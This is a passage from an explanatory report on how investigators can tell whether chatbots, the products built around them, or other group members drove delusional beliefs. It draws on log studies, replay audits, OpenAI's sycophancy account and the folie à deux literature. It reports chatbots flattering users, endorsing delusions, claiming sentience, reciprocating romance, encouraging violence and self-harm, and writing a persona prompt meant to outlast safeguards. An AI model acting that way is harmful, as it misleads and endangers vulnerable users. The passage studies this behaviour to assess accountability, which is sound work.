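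The researchers, who included a psychiatrist and a psychologist, read samples and drew up 53 codes, or labels for a message, which they then reduced to 28. Some codes describe what the user does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others what the chatbot does, such as claiming to be sentient. A Google model then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or higher counted as a match for most codes, but codes concerning harm required at least 9.

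In the published version of the study, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. The chatbot often rephrased and extended what the user had written, adding that the user was unique or that the idea had grand implications. Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. All 19 expressed friendship towards it, treated it as a person, and received messages in which it misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

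When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and seek retribution afterwards. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases.

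The overall rates for sycophancy and delusion are averages across participants, so the heaviest user doesn't dominate them. This makes a big difference for some codes. The machine coded about 26% of all chatbot messages as showing romantic interest, but the average participant's rate was 9.1%. If an investigator combined a group's logs, the member who wrote most could similarly make romantic interest look common throughout the group.

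### What coding errors do to the evidence

To check the machine, three people judged each of 560 messages without seeing its answers. The machine matched their majority judgement 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was .566, where 1 is perfect. The people's agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at .613, so some of these judgements are hard for people too.

The machine seldom missed anything that people flagged, but it also flagged much that they didn't, and they rejected 116 of its 299 flags. In the half of the 560 messages that had been drawn at random, the machine flagged 49 and people flagged 25. The study's rates may therefore be too high, though by different amounts for different codes. People accepted 15 of 18 flags for positive affirmation, which accounts for much of the sycophancy. They accepted only 4 of 13 flags for telling users that they or their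 ideas had grand significance, so the reported rate of 37.5% for that code is doubtful.

Two researchers also read every message that the machine had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85.2%), but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (61.7%). A report that only counted flags would have wrongly attributed violent thoughts to users in 51 messages. In the smaller check, people had accepted eight out of ten flags for each code, so ten examples are too few to establish that a code is reliable.

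The researchers used only the confirmed messages to calculate how chatbots responded to violent thoughts. But they don't describe a similar check of every reply, and in the smaller test people accepted only three of ten flags for encouraging or facilitating violence. Flags on replies to openly violent messages are probably more reliable, but the finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases could still be an overestimate. Also, only two participants had five or more violent messages.

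A mistaken flag can also reverse a message's meaning. In one reply, the chatbot begged a user to put down a knife. The machine coded this as discouraging violence towards others, although the user seemed to be the one in danger.

Moore and colleagues recommend their tool for broad statistics, or for filtering messages before people read them. In a case about real people, somebody should read every message on which a conclusion depends, along with the messages around it. They should also read a random sample of the messages the tool did not flag, because checking only flagged messages can't reveal what it missed. If a random sample of 300 contains no threats, the rate of missed threats among unflagged messages is probably below 1%, but in the largest of the 19 histories, 1% would be about 1,200 messages.

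### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations. These associations alone don't show that the messages kept people talking, though someone accusing a company of designing its product to hook users might well cite them.

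Moore and colleagues compared messages with and without each code at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. At the halfway point, a conversation with more messages left is simply a longer conversation, so the result shows mainly that romance and claims of sentience occur in long conversations. It doesn't establish that these topics make conversations longer. People may talk longer when they want companionship than when they want a recipe, and a long conversation gives a romance more time to develop. The researchers acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

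After users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures call for similar caution because the baseline is all messages from all participants, including people who never flirted with a chatbot, so some of the increase reflects who was talking. Still, the chatbot did often reciprocate, and that is part of its behaviour regardless of how it affected the length of the conversation.

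### What self-reported victims cannot show

All 19 histories came from people who reported harm, or from their families, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Like the Human Line Project's reports, these histories can't show how often chatbots harm people. They also can't show which behaviour is dangerous, because there is no comparison with users who weren't harmed. If chatbots also flatter those users in 70% of their messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The researchers also warn that their codes can't separate delusional conversations from others.

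Many of the records were also incomplete. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, so nobody could see what had led up to it. The study contains no official diagnoses.

Each log records one person talking with a chatbot. The log that comes closest to involving a group is from a participant who tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet seeking to unify figures from various religions. The summary of that log doesn't mention any followers. If there were any, investigators would need their messages to see what they came to believe.

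Interviews can fill some of these gaps. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees described dismissing their relatives' concerns and acting on their beliefs in the real world, which a chat log may not record. One now says that the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". This is a later interpretation, and the log is better evidence on this point because it can show whether the chatbot or the user brought up grandiose ideas first.

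### Who introduced an idea, and who kept it going

To find out who led whom, an investigator can trace each important belief back to its earliest appearance in the chats, the uploaded documents and the group's messages. The answer can differ from one belief to the next, even for the same person.

One participant in Moore and colleagues' study came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, which the user pasted into several conversations and kept revising. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user had requested and spread the persona, but the chatbot had written it and presented it as a discovery.

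*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of loop "bidirectional belief amplification". A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, makes it sound reasonable. The user is inclined to accept support for what he already believes, so he returns with a stronger version. The chatbot's next reply draws on the conversation, which now includes that version, and agrees again, so the exchange can produce a full delusion that was not there at the start.

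They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each began with a worker who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left him out of lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the effect from user to chatbot was slightly larger (0.450).

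This shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model. It is weak evidence about people, because no person took part and the researchers had instructed both copies how to behave, in some cases telling the chatbot to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can learn little about human thinking from simulated users and that much of their proposal is speculative.

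### Measuring influence in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in the 19 real chat histories. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated four kinds of influence: the chatbot's on the user, the user's on the chatbot, and each one's on its own later messages.

Each influence builds up with new delusional messages and fades with time. For the chatbot's influence on the user, the model updates a running total before every user message:

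new total = r × (old total + delusional chatbot messages since the user last wrote)

Here r is the fraction that remains after each turn. The model multiplies this total by a number for the strength of the influence, does the same for the user's own earlier messages, and adds both to the user's baseline. The result is the log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion. A log-odds increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

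The total influence depends heavily on how quickly it fades. If every message is delusional and the influence loses half its force each turn (r = 0.5), the total never rises above 1. If it takes ten turns to lose half its force (r is about 0.93), the total can climb to nearly 14. A weak influence that lasts can therefore matter more than a strong one that soon fades.

| Influence | Average increase in log-odds | Messages with odds raised at least 1.65 times | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4 times | Turns over which it remained detectable |
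|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 |
| User on self | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% | 10 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.38 | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9 |
| User on chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 4 |

The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier words was by far the strongest influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next reply would endorse a delusion. The average effects of the other three influences are too uncertain to rank. Users tended to cause sharp but brief changes in the chatbot, while the chatbot influenced them for longer. A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data substantially better than one without it.

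These results complicate the usual explanation that a sycophantic chatbot simply follows its user. A user might introduce a prophecy and then go back to asking about dinner, while the chatbot keeps returning to the prophecy. Several such exchanges in a log would be good evidence that the chatbot was sustaining the belief, and a jury could understand them without statistics.

### Does statistical influence amount to cause?

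Mehta and colleagues' method resembles what economists call Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Despite the name, this is a test of prediction, and a third factor can make one message predict the next even if the first didn't cause the second.

In the hypothetical case of the meditation teacher's "dead master" chatbot, each reply would endorse the delusion, so each would predict the next. The statistical model could count this as the chatbot influencing itself. But deleting one reply would change little, because the teacher's instruction would still be there. An investigator who had the log but not the instruction might blame the chatbot for what the teacher's instruction caused.

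Something outside the conversation can have a similar effect. If a user has not slept for three days, or his followers are praising him in another app, his messages may become more delusional for hours. The chatbot's agreement during those hours would predict his next message even if it did not influence him.

Errors in the labels could add to the problem. The model treats every label as correct, though people accepted only about three-quarters of the flags for chatbots endorsing delusions and two-thirds of those for users. The machine in Moore and colleagues' study also read the preceding messages when coding each one. If the labels for this analysis came from the same procedure, one delusional message could have made the next look delusional too, which would make the influence seem to last longer than it did.

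Mehta and colleagues warn against reading their findings as causal evidence. They could not run the decisive experiment because inducing delusions in people would be unethical. They also measured only endorsements, so the study doesn't show whether a correction from the chatbot would have helped.

The causal interpretation is more convincing for some influences than for others. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation as input, so its old replies can directly affect its new ones, and researchers can test this by replaying the conversation with those replies removed. They can't rerun a person in the same way, so the chatbot's effect on the user is the hardest to establish, yet claims of harm usually depend on it. For a particular member, the statistics are most useful for finding stretches of conversation to read closely. Her comments to a friend before and after one of those stretches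 would be better evidence that it changed her mind.

None of the 19 histories was a group chat, and the method would be much harder to apply to one. The number of possible influences, including each speaker's influence on themselves, rises from four with two speakers to 25 with four friends and a chatbot. Some of the most important may happen during phone calls and dinners that left no record.

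## Testing what the model and the product each contributed

Investigators can learn from a log that a chatbot agreed with a member fifty times, but they can't learn what she would have believed if it had agreed less. They can test part of this by giving the same conversation to a different chatbot to see whether it agrees less. They first need some reason to think that a chatbot's agreement affects what people believe, since one might expect a sensible person to discount it.

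### How agreement could mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly and wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but she starts out believing there is a 50% chance they are dangerous.

Each conversation has 100 rounds. In every round she states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks up two facts and reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

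new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of hearing this fact if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of hearing it if they are safe)

Each fact is weak evidence, with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A report that points to danger multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report that points to safety divides them by 1.5. She becomes more than 99% certain of danger once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

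An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. With these numbers, it leads the user to false certainty less than 1% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The setting π is the share of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

If she happens to voice a worry early on, the sycophantic chatbot supports it, as it would any other view, so she believes it a little more, voices it more often and gets more support. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. False certainty was already significantly more common at π = 0.1 than with the impartial chatbot, and it reached 50% at π = 1. At that point the replies contain no information about vaccines, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

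They also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer at every setting, so the feedback does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Only 40% of the facts support the false belief, but the chatbot chooses between two each round, and at least one of them supports it in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore reinforce the false belief in most rounds without saying anything untrue.

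Warning the user also helped. A warned user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and works out how much from its replies. If it agrees constantly, she notices and stops learning from it. But when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, enough replies are informative that she keeps listening, and false certainty remains significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. With both remedies combined, the effect was still significant from π = 0.2 upwards. Selected truths produced false certainty in warned users more often than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect.

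### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the chatbot is her only source of information. A friend or doctor who supplied impartial facts would tend to pull her back towards the truth.

The result also depends on how likely she thought the idea was at the start. Few people would think it as likely as not that they are the messiah. If she began at a million to one against, she would need 46 more reports in favour than against, instead of twelve, and she would hardly ever voice the idea that sets off the feedback. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes false certainty rarer, though they say the pattern remains. The model therefore fits a suspicion that someone already takes seriously better than a wild idea they would initially dismiss.

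π is also hard to estimate for a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. In the test that produced this estimate, models dropped a correct answer to match a user's mistaken one only about 15% of the time, so the estimate must include less harmful kinds of agreement.

The user in this model would give up her false certainty if she saw enough contrary facts, so the model doesn't explain why a patient keeps a delusion. It is still useful against the argument that only gullible people are at risk. It covers one user with one chatbot, so we need a different kind of test to find out whether the chatbot's replies made a difference in a real group.

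### Replaying a conversation

In a replay, an investigator sends the same text again with one thing changed. They might use a different model or an earlier version of the same model, clear the memory, or remove someone's custom instructions. If the harmful reply becomes much rarer, whatever they replaced or removed probably contributed to it.

The investigator should choose the important replies before running any tests, to avoid picking those that give the desired result. The investigator should then rebuild the original setup and check that it still produces similar replies. In the DelusionEval replays, for example, missing hidden instructions or a different version of GPT-4o may have made the replies milder than the originals, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. An investigator who skipped this check could credit a rival model with an improvement that came from differences between the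 rebuilt setup and the original.

Each setup needs many runs, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a harmful reply appears in none of 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%. If it appears in none of 100 runs, that limit falls to about 3%. The published audits mostly collect one reply per prompt, which is reasonable for comparing averages over many prompts but not for judging one reply in one person's log.

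People should then score the replies without knowing which setup produced them, and at least some replies need more than one rater. Raters can agree well on this kind of material, but in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* the correlation between two student raters was 0.41 across all behaviours and only 0.09 for harmful advice. That paper's scores for harmful advice are nearly useless on their own. Its main results are more reliable, because they were the same whichever rater's scores the researchers used.

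### Why audits disagree about the same model

Early tests used invented conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 16 scripts of twelve messages each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to acting on a delusion. A ninth model scored the replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), and the average was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested getting help. Models did worse when the script only hinted at the delusion.

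Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5, 1.08 for GPT-4o and 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the same model was among the worst in a later audit, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026). Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed and isolated man who gradually comes to believe that technology is targeting him. Four people rated the replies. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of four models that never treated his messages as possible signs of illness.

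The two audits used different scripts, and one used a model as its judge, so each result could be right for its own script. If a company cites a good benchmark score, that is therefore weak evidence of how its chatbot treated a particular member. Using that member's own conversation as the script would be a much better test.

Recognising an illness also didn't always lead to protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised the possibility of illness on day 7, but never advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o didn't raise it until day 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it on day 3 and told him to step away, which Sterna and colleagues criticise as premature.

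### Does a long conversation wear a model down?

A company might argue that a user's persistence overcame its safeguards. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the earlier conversation matters. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee document evidence that reality is a simulation.

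The team then gave five models the same test messages with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. The messages included one about stopping psychiatric medication and another about cutting off family. People who didn't know which model had written a reply scored its risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with the first 50 turns and 2.12 with the full history. GPT-5.2 Instant's average fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 with the first 50 turns, and it suggested help more often. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded more safely with some of the history. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, so Lee's persistence could hardly explain those replies.

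These results weaken the argument that any chatbot would give way eventually. But they come from one invented user, and the raters knew how much history each model had received. In real logs, Moore and colleagues found that more history made GPT-5.4 more likely to produce delusional replies. Lee's history may have contained warning signs so obvious that a well-trained model would almost certainly detect them. An investigator should replay a real member's log at several lengths.

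Moore and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these audits, though companies have since released others. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and about 70% for Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% in the original logs.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour 32.3% of the time, and its successor GPT-4o did worse. Claude Opus 4.7 formed close or romantic relationships with users in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

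Such differences show that developers' choices affect these behaviours. But harm that happened in 2025 is more fairly assessed against models available at the time, because a 2026 model shows only what later became possible. The comparison with models from the time is also likely to matter in a legal claim about defective design.

### The app and the model inside it

Almost all of these tests used direct access to the model instead of the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares the two. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led. Student assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, while software sent them directly to what OpenAI described as the same models. There were 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The scores below combine the number and strength of harmful behaviours (such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion) and protective ones (such as disagreeing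 or suggesting help) in an average reply.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct access | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, direct access | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o did much better in the app than through direct access, and it suggested help 40 times as often. An investigator who tested GPT-4o only through direct access could therefore blame ChatGPT for replies that its users were less likely to see. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour between the app and direct access is well within the margin of error.

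But the app's advantage didn't last. After about 15 turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated conversations about as much in the app as with direct access. Many conversations in documented cases were far longer than that.

The audit can't identify what made the app safer, which could have been hidden instructions or a safety filter. OpenAI had also said that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, so some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app may not have come from GPT-4o. The testers used temporary chats to keep the conversations separate, so the audit also didn't test the effects of memory.

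### Telling the layers apart

| Layer | What to change in the replay | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use another model and keep everything else the same | The instructions may have been written to suit the first model |
| An update | Compare the versions before and after it | The company may have changed its hidden instructions on the same day |
| Memory | Remove the stored memories | The user's own claims may be what the memory contains |
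| The company's hidden instructions | Remove or replace them, or compare the app with direct access | Filters or a switch to another model could have the same effect |
| A custom chatbot's author | Remove the author's instructions and files | The model may have added claims of its own |

Even if a replay points to training, several parts of training could be responsible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings, although the usual explanation is that raters reward flattery. Raters chose the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Often the answer they chose agreed with a user who was right.

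Companies also train models with automated judges, which score replies against written criteria. Criteria that reward supportiveness or empathy may also reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised such values, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played them down. They had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows what can happen, not what usually does. The result matters for responsibility because a company writes its own criteria, whereas it doesn't choose the public's taste for agreement, only how to use it.

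Studies of memory have found mixed results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on information about the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems and found up to 40% more sycophancy than when the model was given the conversation itself. They attribute this mainly to the systems' summaries, which keep fragments of what the user said and lose the corrections. For example, a memory might record that a man has discovered a cure but omit the reply explaining why it wouldn't work.

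By contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information did not significantly affect agreement with users' factual errors in eight of nine models. Personal information did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations. Memory may therefore matter more when a user asks whether he has a special destiny than when he gets a chemistry question wrong. Because the results are mixed, the investigator has to test the effect of the member's own stored memories.

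A model and a product's instructions can also combine to produce a reply that either alone would rarely produce. In the hypothetical case of the meditation teacher, her chatbot speaks as a dead master and tells a student that he is the master's true heir. Suppose an investigator replays the student's conversation 100 times in each of four setups. The claim appears 30 times with the original model and the teacher's instructions, twice with the original model without her instructions, three times with another model and her instructions, and never with the other model without her instructions. The claim then depends on both the model and her instructions, and changing either would have prevented most instances of it.

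The investigator could repeat the test with the other eleven students' conversations. If the chatbot names several of them as the heir, what this student wrote had little to do with the claim. Researchers have used this method only on conversations between one person and one chatbot, and none of the audits above replayed a group's custom chatbot or shared chat.

### GPT-4o in the spring of 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one model's behaviour changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main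 training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night the company changed the hidden instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

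OpenAI's account helps to separate the model's contribution from the product's. OpenAI traces the sycophancy to training, yet the company reduced it by changing the hidden instructions before replacing the model. OpenAI adds that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Its admissions of mistakes are credible, but it published no rates, and its account suits the company in one respect by confining the problem to a few days.

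Those few days came too late to explain the start of spiralism. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a trickle over the next few months and a sudden surge at the very start of April. She therefore suspects an update from 27 March. ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, which many users credited, arrived on 10 April, after the surge had begun. OpenAI might have been testing the feature earlier, though Lopez doubts the tests were large enough. She also dates the sycophantic release to 28 April, which was actually the day OpenAI began to withdraw it, but the release still came after the surge had begun.

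Her argument rules out the late-April update as the origin because the behavior was already spreading by then, although the update could have made existing cases worse. Her case for the 27 March update is weaker because it rests on timing alone. A popular prompt or an influx of new users could also have produced a surge that week. Users may also have talked to the chatbot for weeks before posting about it, which would mean some cases began before 27 March. To test her theory, OpenAI could give the versions from before and after that date the same ordinary opening messages and count how often each version claims to have awakened.

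Dates can also narrow down the cause in a group case. Robert Edward Grant's chatbot, The Architect, declared itself sentient almost two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version, so that version is a poor explanation for the claim unless memory or earlier conversation carried the version's replies into the later exchange.

### What can defeat the test

Outsiders sometimes can't test the relevant model because it is no longer available to them. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used on 25 April 2025, and a related version may behave differently. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so their scores don't show how the April 2025 version behaved.

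Even a model that is still available can change while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 by direct access with a mid-August test that had used the same prompts. Harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviours were more common by October. An investigator who tested only in October might have cleared the model without learning how it had behaved in August.

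If the company won't reveal its hidden instructions or which model answered, the investigator can compare whole products but can't tell whether a difference between them came from the model or from the rest of the product.

Random variation is a deeper problem, because a replay can only estimate how likely a harmful reply was, and the member received one particular reply. Suppose the original model produces a harmful reply 30% of the time and a safer model does so 5% of the time. Over 50 similar messages, even the safer model would produce at least one harmful reply about 92% of the time, if the replies were independent. If one such reply was enough to convince the member, switching models might not have prevented the harm.

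The hardest problem is that the user might have answered a different reply differently. In a replay, the safer model gets the next message the user actually sent after the original chatbot encouraged him, which he might never have sent to the safer model. Sterna and colleagues used a fixed script, so their simulated man carried on as before no matter how often a chatbot urged him to seek help. The replayed history also contains harmful replies that the safer model might never have written, which could make it look worse than if it had handled the conversation from the start.

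Researchers can let a simulated user respond to each reply, as in the comparison of ChatGPT's app with direct access, but the result depends on how they told the simulated user to behave. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adapting the chatbot's replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages substantially weakened the later escalation. This suggests that better replies can change the course of a conversation, but researchers can't use it to predict what a particular person would have done.

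The best evidence on that point is how the member reacted when the chatbot disagreed with him. If he dropped an idea after a sceptical reply, a more sceptical chatbot might well have helped him. If he kept asking for new replies until he got the one he wanted, or took the question to another app, a safer model would probably have made less difference. He may also have asked his friends, and replaying the chatbot can't show what they would have told him.

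## Tracing influence between the members

In 1877, the psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret coined the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that passes from one person to another. According to *Folie a Deux*, they set three conditions: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion has some plausibility.

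Doctors call the first person to have the delusion the primary and the person who adopts it the secondary. In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four forms, which the medical reference work StatPearls still lists.

| Form | What happens | What it suggests about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | A psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, and the secondary's belief soon fades once they are apart | The primary is the main source, and contact keeps the belief going |
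| Simultaneous | Two close people, both predisposed, become psychotic together | Neither need have caused the other's illness |
| Communicated | The secondary resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it after separation | The primary probably started it, but something else now sustains it |
| Induced | Someone who is already psychotic adopts new delusions from another psychotic person | The primary supplied the new content but not the original illness |

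An investigator can't assume that the dominant person was the primary. *Shared Delusion* points out that a child can pass a delusion to a parent, though doctors rarely describe this. Sharon notes in *Shared Psychotic Disorder* (2018) that the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's previous manual, required "temporal or contextual evidence" that contact with one person had induced the delusion in the other. The same standard is sensible for groups.

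How people justify a belief can also indicate where they got it. In QOSHE's *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause “Digital Folie à Deux”* (2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre recalls a mother and her ten-year-old son who entered hospital together with paranoid delusions. She defended hers by describing her own inner experiences, while he repeated what she had told him. In a group, "it told me" describes getting a belief directly from the chatbot, while "he showed me what it wrote" describes getting it through another member. But a follower who hears a belief from her leader and later uses the chatbot herself may soon have her own experiences to support it, which would obscure where she got it.

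### What the case reviews found

Most published cases of shared psychosis come from families. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, reviewed cases from 1942 to 1993 and found that 90.2% involved couples, siblings, or a parent and child. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, added 42 cases from 1993 to 2005, 41 within families and one between friends. They excluded any case in which more than one person took on the delusion from someone else, so their review can't show how a delusion spreads through a group.

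The classic cases also developed slowly. In the reports that gave a figure, the secondary had been exposed to the primary's psychosis for about six years on average. A belief that spreads among online friends in two weeks may work quite differently.

Social isolation affected 64.3% of the pairs in the newer review and 67.3% in the older one, although Arnone and colleagues quote 84% for the older one. Neither review had a comparison group of isolated couples without delusions, so we can't tell from these percentages how much isolation adds to the risk.

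The secondary was often less healthy than traditionally assumed. Of the 42 secondaries in the newer review, 12 had another diagnosis, including six with schizophrenia. In the older cases, 33 of 61 had a family history of mental illness. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the primary may sometimes have affected only when a susceptible person fell ill. In that case, a leader could have brought on an illness early without being the reason for it.

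Nobody knows how often separation alone brings recovery. It was the only treatment for eight of Arnone and colleagues' 42 secondaries, but they don't report how many of the eight recovered. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 48 children from 30 families. Of the 45 with enough information, 18 had initially been separated from the adults involved, and their symptoms had no different outcome from those of the other children. An older study of identical twins, cited in *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*, found that most improved only briefly or not at all after separation.

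Newer evidence doesn't support the traditional view, repeated by Alexander, that separation is usually enough to cure the second person. Sharon describes a woman who had adopted the delusions of her husband, who had Huntington's disease. She improved quickly once they were apart. But Sharon also reports that recovery most often follows separation together with antipsychotic drugs, which makes it hard to tell what helped. StatPearls warns that separation alone may even make the condition worse, so it isn't a harmless test for relatives to try.

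The older claim also relies on circular reasoning. StatPearls advises doctors to reconsider the diagnosis if the delusions persist after separation. This is reasonable medical advice, but it excludes cases where separation failed, which makes separation look more effective than it is.

### Separation when the chatbot comes too

In a classic case of shared delusion, moving the secondary (the person who adopted the delusion from someone else) out of the house separated them from its main source. But a follower who moves back to her parents' home may still have the leader's custom chatbot on her phone. The leader can rewrite its instructions from anywhere, so she could be reading the leader's ideas every night even if the two never speak. A general-purpose chatbot might also have the group's beliefs stored in its memory.

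So if her belief persists, that no longer suggests that she has an independent illness or has made the belief her own. The investigator needs to know the dates of her last contact with the leader, with other members, and with the chatbot.

Suppose the leader goes into hospital, and the followers who keep using the chatbot still hold the belief while those who stop using it lose interest. The chatbot may be sustaining the belief, but the most committed believers would also be the most likely to keep using it. Changes in members' beliefs after a service failure or a model's retirement would be better evidence, because these events affect committed and doubtful members alike.

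Access to a chatbot could also help. The secondaries in the old case reports often had nobody else to consult, but a wife who privately asks a chatbot about her husband's mission has a source he doesn't control. Whether it challenges the mission depends on the model and on what she has already told it. These possibilities are inferences from families and individual users, since no study has separated the members of a chatbot-using group and followed them afterward.

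### Persuasion, similarity or a common source

Suppose six friends all believe that a chatbot is awake and describe it the same way. One of them may have persuaded the rest. The six may have become friends because such ideas already appealed to them, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Or each of them may have got the same claims from the same product.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a boy named Ian, whose parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him, or because they became friends through a love of thrills. He could also say yes because he and Joey are both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, and jumping is safer than staying.

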